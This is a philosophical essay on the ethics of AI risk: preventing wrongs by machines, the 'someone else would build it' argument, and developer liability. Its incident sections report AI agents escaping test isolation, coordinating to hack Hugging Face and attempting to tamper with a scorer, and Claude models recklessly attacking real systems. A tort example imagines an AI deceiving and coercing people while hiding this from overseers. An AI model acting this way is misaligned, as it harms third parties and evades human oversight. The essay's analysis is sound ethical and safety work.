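Mogensen's objection about machines targets the Wrong-Preventing Principle. An ambulance is rushing several patients to hospital and is about to run over a man in its path. If a bystander stops it, the man will live but the patients will die. Suppose that running him over would be wrong even to save the patients. The principle gives the bystander an extra reason to stop the ambulance if a person is driving, but not if it drives itself, because then nobody is about to act wrongly. The bystander would therefore have to check whether there is a driver before deciding whether to intervene. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, since the man will be killed in both cases if the bystander does nothing.

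If the bonus, b, is large enough, it could matter a lot whether the bystander checks for a driver. Say there are five patients and b is 6, so that preventing one wrongful death counts as much as preventing seven other deaths. She should stop the ambulance if a human is driving, because 7 is more than 5, but let it go if there is no driver, because 1 is less than 5. If the windows are tinted, she has to estimate the probability, p, that someone is driving. Stopping the ambulance is then worth 1 + 6p, which is more than 5 only if p is above two-thirds. If most ambulances in the city drive themselves, p is below one-half, so she should let the ambulance go, even though the man will die.

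If the bonus were small, checking for a driver would matter only when the numbers on each side were nearly equal. That weakens the objection but doesn't answer it, because the bystander would still have to check in those cases.

A defender of the principle could say that the driverless ambulance also involves a wrong, committed earlier by its designers, and that the bystander can respond to it. The designers do seem to have acted wrongly if they programmed the ambulance to run people over whenever this would save more patients. But this helps the defender less than it first appears, because they finished programming it long ago. Their wrong is as much in the past as the push in Tracks, and the bystander can only prevent its harm.

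The Poisoner case suggests a way around this. The poisoner has already filled the teapot, but she has not killed anyone until somebody drinks. If the designers likewise haven't killed the man until the ambulance hits him, stopping the ambulance prevents them from becoming his killers. Someone who accepts this should also agree with McMahan that vaccinating a poisoner's victims makes the wrong less serious.

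Even then, the ambulance may have learned to run people over by itself, despite careful training and testing. If nobody acted wrongly at any stage, the extra reason disappears again. The bystander no longer has to look through the window for a driver, but she would need to know whether the manufacturer had been negligent, which might take a court several years to decide. Tracing the wrong back to the developer therefore makes the principle harder to follow in an emergency.

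Another reply gives up the idea that the extra reason depends on anyone acting wrongly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm thinks machines can violate a victim's moral status just as human agents can. Perhaps the bystander should object to what is about to happen to the man, whoever or whatever is driving. This gives the same answer in both versions of the case. But a defender of this reply must explain why an ambulance can violate his status and a virus can't. The defender might say that the ambulance selects him as an acceptable loss, while a virus selects nobody. That explanation would cover a grid system that sacrifices a region to meet its targets, but not one that cuts the power because of a malfunction.

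A donor who stops a reckless developer before release mostly avoids these problems, because she doesn't need to know whether the system would have acted as a tool, an animal or a person.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, on a test of their hacking ability. They got around these restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and attacked other companies' systems. OpenAI calls these "dangerous actions that no human directed".

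*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, the agents' most common aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Nobody died, but the attack had the structure of an emergent catastrophe on a small scale.

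Whether OpenAI did this depends partly on whether the agents' choices count as free choices that come between the company and the break-in. Some agents seem to have been more capable of such choices than animals are. One recorded that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and others refused to take part because it was unethical. But OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Behaviour that varies so much with conditions the company controls seems closer to that of a dog whose owner let it off the lead than to a burglar's free choice. So it is reasonable to say that OpenAI broke into Hugging Face through its agents, though it didn't mean to.

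OpenAI could not have foreseen the exact route, because the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, but the general kind of behaviour was much easier to foresee. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board, and others reaching the internet without permission, about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended methods, as the dog's owner did with the shoes.

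The test gave the agents a motive to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The intrusion was foreseeable by the standard of whether known precautions would have worked.

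OpenAI accepted a good deal of responsibility. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it had responded poorly to early warnings. But the technical report, as Axios quotes it, says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post published the same day says they "should have". Only the second wording is an admission that OpenAI failed to do something it ought to have done. In both versions, OpenAI describes failing to prevent what the agents did, not carrying out the attack itself. The outside inquiry can't settle the matter, because its agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour and not the company's safeguards.

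### Anthropic's change of mind

The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment.

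At first Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, since the models had arguably had good reason to think the targets were part of a simulation. It acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand, or watching the tests as they ran, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Although its partner was also involved, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That commits Anthropic to repairing the problem, but the words "as if" leave open who was at fault.

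Anthropic withdrew much of the excuse in its September 2026 assessment, which added a fourth incident. It now thought that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. In the most serious case, researchers reran the model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original record with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, an internal research model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real, although in most reruns it carried on.

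Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in earlier reports on its models, so it knew of the general tendencies, but its checks before release had not revealed how severe they were. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A faulty connection, by contrast, is an ordinary mistake that a routine check could have caught, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

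After the first incident and the September assessment, Anthropic also couldn't call a similar incident in future unforeseeable. In 150 simulated runs of a similar exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so 31 and 33 per cent of the time. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary use.

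The Hugging Face intrusion is also a real version of Mogensen's ambulance with tinted windows. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Until then, the intruders might have been human criminals, a badly supervised AI or an AI whose developer had taken every precaution. It would have been absurd for Hugging Face's engineers to find out which before locking them out. A defender of the Wrong-Preventing Principle can agree, because the engineers had ample reason to protect their systems whoever was responsible. But if they had been able to stop only one of two equally damaging intrusions, the principle would have implied that they should find out who, if anyone, was to blame for each.

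## Is building frontier AI still wrong if someone else would build it anyway?

When critics ask companies to stop building the most capable AI systems, a common reply is that a rival would carry on, perhaps less carefully. This is the replaceability argument, that an act is not wrong, or is less wrong, because someone else would otherwise do it. The argument applies to the developer's gamble in the donor example as follows.

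1. If the developer did not take its gamble, a rival would take one at least as dangerous at about the same time.
2. So the gamble leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. An act wrongs people only if it leaves somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. So the gamble wrongs nobody.

People use "if I don't, someone else will" to mean different things. A weapons chemist might mean that the weapon will exist whatever he does, so his work makes no difference. He might mean that he would make it less deadly than his replacement would. Or he might admit that the work is wrong but think nobody should blame him for refusing to make a pointless sacrifice.

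If the chemist's work is permissible because it makes no difference or is better than what his replacement would do, a bystander has no wrong to prevent. If he is merely excused, his work is still wrong, and any extra reason a bystander has to prevent wrongs still applies.

### The chemist's job

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist in poor health with small children, who can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who will advance the research faster.

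Williams thought that utilitarians would have to tell George to accept, and that they would be wrong. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that it is an attack on George's integrity to require him to drop his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans make that useful.

An appeal to integrity supports George if he refuses, but it is a weak objection to a chemist who accepts. A chemist who has no objection to weapons work doesn't betray his convictions by taking the job, and the people his weapons might kill have a complaint that has nothing to do with his integrity. George's integrity also gives an onlooker little reason to get involved.

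Glover discusses a similar scientist in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He notes that the defence that someone else would do the work anyway excuses far too much, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or supervise a gas chamber. But he thinks the defence is very hard to refute if we judge acts mainly by their consequences.

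Asking what would happen if everybody did the same doesn't help. Following David Lyons, Glover points out that a full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that someone equally qualified would take the job if he refused. If all scientists in exactly that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if they all refused. A test that ignores what other people will do can also have terrible implications. It might require a country to disarm because it would be good if every country did, even if its enemies would then destroy it. AI developers who worry about foreign rivals make much the same point.

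Glover prefers to ask whether the scientist really makes no difference. If he refuses the job, he can do useful research instead, and can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Refusing on principle may also make the work a little less respectable among his colleagues, whereas an applicant who was turned down would only complain about the job market. These effects won't always be enough, especially if the scientist is obscure and has a large family to support. But it could matter enormously if someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell refused to go along, and a leading AI company is more like Russell than like the obscure scientist.

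Glover also warns against treating a tiny difference as no difference. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. *Making No Difference* (2019), Pomona College's teaching notes on the essay, records a student's doubt about whether such a small share makes an act wrong, since everyone in Los Angeles adds a little to the smog. This doubt applies less to AI, because only a few companies share responsibility for the danger.

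### The second assassin

Suppose an assassin shoots a man, and a second assassin was waiting to shoot him if the first did not. Hardly anyone thinks the shooting was permissible just because the victim would have died that afternoon anyway. The first assassin killed him, and the victim had a claim against each assassin not to be killed. If one assassin's presence justified the other's killing, two people could murder someone without wronging anyone, as long as each was ready to do it if the other didn't.

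So the third step of the argument is false as it stands, because the shooting wrongs the victim even though it leaves him no worse off than he would otherwise have been.

Derek Parfit rejected that step while still holding that acts can be wrong because of their effects. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference, but together they harm him. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The responsible group, he argued, is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

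If three companies are each building a system that could cause the same catastrophe, each may be able to say truthfully that withdrawing alone would change nothing. But the danger would go away if all three withdrew, so on Parfit's view each may be acting wrongly.

On Parfit's view, someone who joins in causing a harm can still act rightly. In another of his cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man at once, without pain. Y does it, and would not have done it if the man had been healthy. The smallest group that could have prevented the man's death is therefore X alone, and Parfit thinks Y acts rightly.

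This suggests asking whether a developer would stop if its rivals did. A developer resembles Y if it builds only because others are building and makes the outcome less bad. If it would keep building for profit or out of curiosity even if its rivals stopped, it is more like one of the two people who shot the same man.

### When the lesser evil is a defence

An act that would normally be wrong has a lesser-evil justification when it is permissible because it prevents something much worse. Williams's other well-known example plausibly has one. Jim, a traveller in South America, finds a captain about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. Williams objected to utilitarianism but still thought that Jim should probably accept.

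The man Jim shoots would have died anyway, like the assassin's victim, but shooting him saves nineteen others. Jim did nothing to create the threat and has no better way to end it. In Williams's story, the villagers also beg him to accept.

The defence would be much weaker if Jim had sold the captain the rifles or could have talked him out of the shooting. It would also be weaker if the villagers had told Jim to leave them alone. Improving a victim's odds is not always enough to justify an act, either. For example, an assassin with poor aim can't justify taking a contract by saying that he is more likely to miss than his replacement.

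MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, offers a comparison more favourable to developers. He imagines Sophie, who could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. If she turned the job down, someone else would take it and probably cause at least as much pollution. MacAskill argues that if her taking the job lowers total emissions, she benefits the same people she is supposed to be harming. He does not extend his argument to hit men or concentration camp guards, because the moral reasons against such work are much stronger.

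Like carbon emissions, AI risk affects nearly everyone. A developer that reduced the total risk would improve the prospects of the people it endangers, unlike a hit man, who picks out one person to kill.

A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog objects that this way of thinking overlooks what an industry does as a whole. It gives the example of packaging mortgages into securities, and argues that everyone in that business would have had to give away more money than they had ever made to undo the harm they caused. The industry's harm is no smaller because each of them may have been replaceable.

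80,000 Hours, the careers charity MacAskill co-founded, had promoted the idea of replaceability. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) nonetheless says that, in most circumstances, you shouldn't dismiss the harm you do directly in a job on the grounds that someone else would do the job instead. That argument shows only that your true impact is smaller than it appears.

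### How developers make the argument

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has defended building AI in several essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he adds that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", though he also thinks building it too fast is reckless.

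His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), explains how a careful developer could make things better than they would be without it. He founded Anthropic on the theory that it could reduce the total risk from AI, including the risk from other companies' models. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Many recruits join because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a Race to the Top, and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

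In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. That pressure may be a reason to blame a company less for continuing to build frontier AI, but it doesn't show that continuing is right.

A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that if fast AI development has about an 80 per cent chance of going well in Anthropic's hands and only 60 per cent in anyone else's, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But on those numbers, Anthropic would also have about a 20 per cent chance of causing the disaster itself if it continued.

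Critics reply that rivals are moving fast partly because Anthropic is. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate. He adds that Anthropic could still set an example from second place. If he is right, a developer comparing building with stopping cannot treat the risks its rivals take as fixed, because some rivals might not take them if it stopped.

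Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable for companies. He also notes that Amodei's company is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down.

Amodei's position doesn't quite match Y's in Parfit's case. He asks governments to slow down every developer, including Anthropic, and says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But he describes stopping as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he expects AI to bring great benefits. He is therefore not building AI only because others are.

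### If leaving raises the risk from 10 to 11 per cent

Suppose a careful developer competes with two rivals, and there is a 10 per cent chance that one of the three will cause human extinction. If the careful developer left, its rivals would take fewer precautions and the total risk would rise to 11 per cent. The table uses invented figures to divide the risk among the developers and assumes a population of eight billion.

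| | Careful developer stays | Careful developer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from the careful developer | 3% | 0% |
| Risk from its rivals | 7% | 11% |
| Total risk | 10% | 11% |
| Expected deaths | 800 million | 880 million |

If expected harm is all that matters, the developer should stay, because leaving would add 80 million expected deaths. On that view, leaving just to avoid complicity would be wrong.

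A strict constraint against gambling with people's lives implies the opposite. By staying, the developer takes a 3 per cent chance of killing everyone, and it can't justify this by the larger risks its rivals would otherwise take. A more moderate deontologist would compare the 240 million expected deaths the developer would cause with the 320 million it would prevent its rivals from causing. That ratio is three to four, and if you may not kill one person to prevent three killings, you presumably may not kill three to prevent four.

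People who accept constraints could still disagree about this developer. In Scheffler's case, A1 would harm P1 for the sake of other people, whereas the developer endangers and protects the same people. A contractualist such as Kumar might let the developer keep building because each person's risk falls from 11 to 10 per cent, but someone who thinks the public must consent would not.

Whether building frontier AI is justified depends as much on the developer's options as on the moral theory. If the developer dropped back to second place and went on publishing safety research, the total risk might be only 9 per cent. A lesser-evil justification fails if an even lesser evil is available, so the developer can't defend a 10 per cent risk on the grounds that the risk would be 11 per cent if someone else built the AI instead.

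The harm-based verdict also depends on an estimate of how leaving would change the total risk, which the developer has an incentive to misjudge. If leaving would reduce the total to 9 per cent, because rivals would feel less pressure, the developer should leave. Each of the three companies may believe that it is the most careful, in which case at least two are mistaken.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and was not responding to any security incident. It would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei called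 six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's model gives a median effect of two to three days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

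Anthropic put off one training run but continued its research, so this estimate is only weak support for the claim that stopping one developer changes almost nothing. The effect could be different if Anthropic closed its research programme or left the industry. One commenter wondered whether the company had reached a natural gap between training runs.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects that if this continued throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would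 delay superintelligence by 37 days. If one company could cause such delays alone, its rivals would not be perfect replacements for it.

Rivals don't always use a pause to race ahead either. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had become the second leading AI company, after OpenAI, to reveal a temporary pause in some of its training. Both had recently found their agents breaking into other organisations' systems, so they may have paused for similar reasons without influencing each other. But Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably when Amodei called for a slower pace that month. Glover describes "spirals", in which one person's choice makes others more likely to do the same, and restraint among AI companies could spread in this way.

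Even a delay of two or three days could matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the capabilities in question will kill everyone. If they do, delaying them by two and a half days would give eight billion people that much more time to live. In expectation, that comes to about 5.5 million years of life. The benefits of AI would also arrive later, so this isn't a pure gain, but it is misleading to say that a small delay to such a huge event makes no difference.

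### What replacement does to a bystander's reason

Replaceability matters differently for the donor than for the developer. Suppose a passer-by can disarm the first assassin, but knows that the second will then shoot the victim. The first assassin still has no excuse, but disarming him would not save the victim or reduce wrongdoing overall, because one wrongful killing would replace another.

The same is true if the donor stops a developer and a rival then takes an equally dangerous and wrongful gamble. The 1,000 expected deaths and the wrong both remain. An equal reason to regret bringing in the rival cancels any extra reason to stop the first developer, as in Mogensen's case where pushing one man would stop a gunman from killing five others.

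If a rival takes over the gamble with probability r, the AI project is worth 1,000 × (1 + b) × (1 − r), while the disease project is still worth 1,000. The two are equal when r is b ÷ (1 + b).

| Bonus, b | Chance of replacement at which the projects are equal |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 1% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |

A bonus of 0.01, about the most that Bowen's vaccine verdict allows, would therefore not change the donor's choice if there were even a 2 per cent chance of replacement. If replacement were 90 per cent likely, b would have to exceed 9 for the donor to prefer the AI project. If the rival were less careful and its gamble carried 1,100 expected deaths, stopping the first developer would do more harm than good.

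The extra reason to stop the first developer would remain even if the replacement acted permissibly. Suppose a public laboratory took over the work with the informed approval of everyone at risk, and its project was just as dangerous. Stopping the first developer would save no lives, but it would still prevent a wrong. With b at 0.01, the donor would value preventing that wrong as much as saving ten lives, while a bystander who cares only about harm would see no reason to stop the developer.

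Otherwise, the donor needs a project that restrains every developer that might step in. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that an explosive acceleration of AI progress would be delayed by a year if, starting in January 2027, AI companies could use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power to make their models more capable. That is far longer than the two or three days Lifland expects from Anthropic's training delay, though Larsen and Dean think even a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

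A limit on American companies alone would leave the same problem between countries. Amodei says these companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so probably an agreement with China. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate. If that failed and China's government seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. So even a critic who wants a pause accepts something like the developers' argument as a last resort.

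If there is a 95 per cent chance that a rival will replace the company, a campaign certain to stop the company would prevent only 50 of the 1,000 expected deaths. A campaign to stop all developers from taking the gamble might be much less likely to succeed, but it would need only a 5 per cent chance of success to prevent as many deaths. Any bonus for preventing wrongs would apply equally to both campaigns.

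## Must AI developers bear the cost of preventing the risks they create?

The donor in the original example pays to stop a gamble that an AI developer is about to take. If the gamble is wrongful, it seems the developer should bear that cost, or at least pay her back. When the danger is a natural disease, nobody owes her this for having created the risk. This difference might strengthen the donor's reason to fund the project that prevents the AI risk, but it might also mean that stopping the gamble is somebody else's responsibility.

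### What a person who creates a threat owes

Much of the philosophy of moral liability comes from debates about self-defence. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) counts a person as liable to be killed when something he has done means that killing him would not wrong him. This differs from deserving to die, because desert gives a reason to harm someone even when it helps nobody, and liability alone does not. McMahan thinks much of his account also applies to lesser harms, which would include the cost of testing a product or delaying its release.

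In *Duty and Liability*, Tadros explains liability through duties that other people may enforce. Suppose a child is drowning and only you can save her. Tadros stipulates that you must do so even if you would lose a finger, but not if you would lose a foot. If you refuse, he thinks someone else may throw you into the pond so that the child can clamber out, even though you will lose the finger. You had a duty to accept that loss, so you had no right to avoid it. Similarly, people can be liable to pay tax without having done anything wrong.

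On this view even the donor may be liable for something, and a wrongdoer is liable for much more. In another of Tadros's cases, two people each hire a hit man to kill the same victim. Tadros thinks they must prevent the murder even if they die doing so. Likewise, suppose it would take $200 million of safety work to make the developer's gamble acceptable. That is far more than anyone could demand of a bystander, but the developer can hardly call it excessive, because it can avoid the expense by not taking the gamble.

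### Does liability require fault?

A developer might take every reasonable precaution and still create a threat. McMahan's example is a driver who looks after his car and drives carefully. A freak event sends the car towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up and killing him. McMahan thinks the driver is liable even though he isn't at fault, because he chose to drive a dangerous machine, knowing there was a tiny chance that he would lose control of it. McMahan admits that this is only a slight moral difference between the two, but one of them has to bear all the harm, and he thinks it is fairer that the driver should. If they could share the harm, the pedestrian might have to accept a minor injury instead of killing him.

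McMahan doesn't hold people responsible for threats they could not have foreseen. If a villain has secretly wired a man's phone to a bomb, the man is not liable for making a call, since phone calls don't normally endanger anyone. Frontier AI developers are more like the driver, because several of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe.

A developer might object that, unlike someone driving for convenience, it is trying to cure diseases. McMahan considers an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident. His account makes this driver liable too, and he finds no principled distinction between driving an ambulance and taking a sick dog to the vet. But he accepts that someone whose action is justified, given all the facts, is not liable. So a developer would escape liability if it had a lesser-evil justification, but not if it merely meant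 well.

Tadros thinks the careful driver is liable to suffer some harm, but not death. The disagreement over whether the driver is liable to be killed matters less for developers, because they would only have to pay for safety work.

McMahan's account is harder to apply before a catastrophe, because he thinks a person must actually cause a threat to be liable. If two drivers impose the same risk on each other and one car goes out of control, only that car's driver is liable. The developer's gamble has a 99 per cent chance of harming nobody, so a government that made such developers pay for precautions would usually be charging a developer that was never going to hurt anyone. McMahan could answer that imposing the risk is already a wrong. The problem is easier to solve on Tadros's view, because a developer can have an enforceable duty to reduce a danger whether or not the disaster would have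 happened. In a draft paper, *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, Tadros compares two women who each write to a hit man, but one woman's letter gets lost in the post. He argues that causing a threat and being at fault each affect liability independently.

Tadros also thinks people can have a stronger duty than a bystander without being at fault. Suppose someone has worked for twenty years for a charity without knowing that it is a front for criminals, who are now planning murders. He thinks she has a stronger duty to prevent the murders than an outsider does, because she contributed to the organisation and earned money from it. By this reasoning, a donor who made her fortune from shares in the developer isn't merely a bystander.

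### Why compensation deters poorly

Tort law lets people who suffer certain wrongs sue for compensation. The prospect of paying gives companies a financial reason to be careful, but this works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is about to release a system with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $200 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. If the disaster would kill everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer no reason to prevent it.

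Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. His post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two further weaknesses in American law. Victims have to prove negligence, and punitive damages, which courts add on top of compensation, are hard to get.

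Courts already apply strict liability, which doesn't require negligence, to some unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to two of them, blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The choice between negligence and strict liability closely matches the debate over whether moral liability requires fault. McMahan thinks tort law would be more just if it held the careful driver liable, but accepts that lawmakers must also consider the consequences. Weil defends strict liability by its consequences. A developer can avoid a finding of negligence just by following established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for better methods.

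### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Weil's solution is to charge developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives the example of an AI system that can't recruit enough people for a clinical trial, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, doing $100,000 of harm to each, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of their compensation.

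Those damages are 200 times the compensation, and Weil acknowledges that courts dislike such high multiples. Courts also traditionally require malice or recklessness, which victims of AI accidents could rarely prove. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules.

The risk is also very hard to estimate. If the jury had put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent instead of 0.2, the damages would have been $20 billion. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk relies on such estimates, at least implicitly, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. That is a fair reply to supporters of regulation, but the jury's estimate could still be inaccurate.

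A more basic problem is that a catastrophe may come without a smaller accident first. If there is only a one-in-ten chance of a case like the clinical trial, a $2 billion award adds $200 million to the developer's expected costs. Juries could multiply awards by ten to compensate, but then many companies couldn't pay them. Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe much less likely. In a comment on his post, Weil accepts this danger and says damages should depend heavily on how far preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

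Others worry that strict liability would discourage innovation. Weil answers that it should discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly. He concedes that tort law can't easily reach foreign developers or address harms that result from competitive pressure. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese companies catch up, and OpenAI responded by taking less care and caused an accident, nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable.

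Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither get coverage nor raise enough money to cover itself could not release its system. This requirement comes closest to making developers pay for prevention, because they would face the cost as soon as they released a system, not after an accident.

### California's suit against OpenAI

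These rules were still a proposal when Harvard (2026) announced that Weil would give a talk on them that February. California has since tried a different approach. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He argues that the resulting danger makes the company a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

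OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since the incident. The first point may be a reason to apply the same rules to its rivals, but neither shows that OpenAI acted permissibly.

Bonta's approach avoids part of the problem with compensation because he is asking for changes before a catastrophe happens. The break-in is also the kind of limited accident on which Weil's proposal depends. But the profits a developer gives up can be much smaller than the expected harm. If a practice earned $300 million and created $2 billion of expected harm, giving up the profits would still leave the public bearing most of the cost. And if the developer had an even chance of never facing a lawsuit, it would expect to keep half the profits. In early December 2026 the case was less than three weeks old,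 so it had settled little about what developers owe.

### Is stopping the gamble someone else's job?

Miller (2020), in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, describes a lifeguard who won't interrupt his lunch to help a struggling swimmer, so a bystander jumps in instead. Miller thinks the lifeguard had a duty of justice to save the swimmer, whereas the bystander acted on a humanitarian duty. The bystander may force the lifeguard to act if he can, and if he carries out the rescue himself, he can claim back any costs from the lifeguard. The lifeguard has no such rights against the bystander. If neither had helped, the swimmer could have complained only that the lifeguard wronged him.

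If the developer is like the lifeguard, the donor's duty to stop the gamble is secondary. Her duty takes effect when the developer fails in its own, and other people generally may not enforce hers. But this doesn't clearly make it weaker than her duty to fight the outbreak. Miller thinks people normally owe rescue as a matter of justice only to someone physically close to them, and the donor may be far from both groups of victims. An outbreak can also have someone in the lifeguard's position, such as a public health agency whose job is to contain it.

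Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, treats helping others as a collective task and argues that it is unfair to demand more of those who do their part because others fail to do theirs. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, describes a case where Jane and John find two children drowning. Each should save one, but John refuses. Murphy's view implies that Jane need not save the second child, even if she could do so with little sacrifice. Horton finds this highly counterintuitive. He agrees that it is unfair to make Jane do John's share, but thinks this unfairness is a weak objection when the extra sacrifice is small and a life is at stake.

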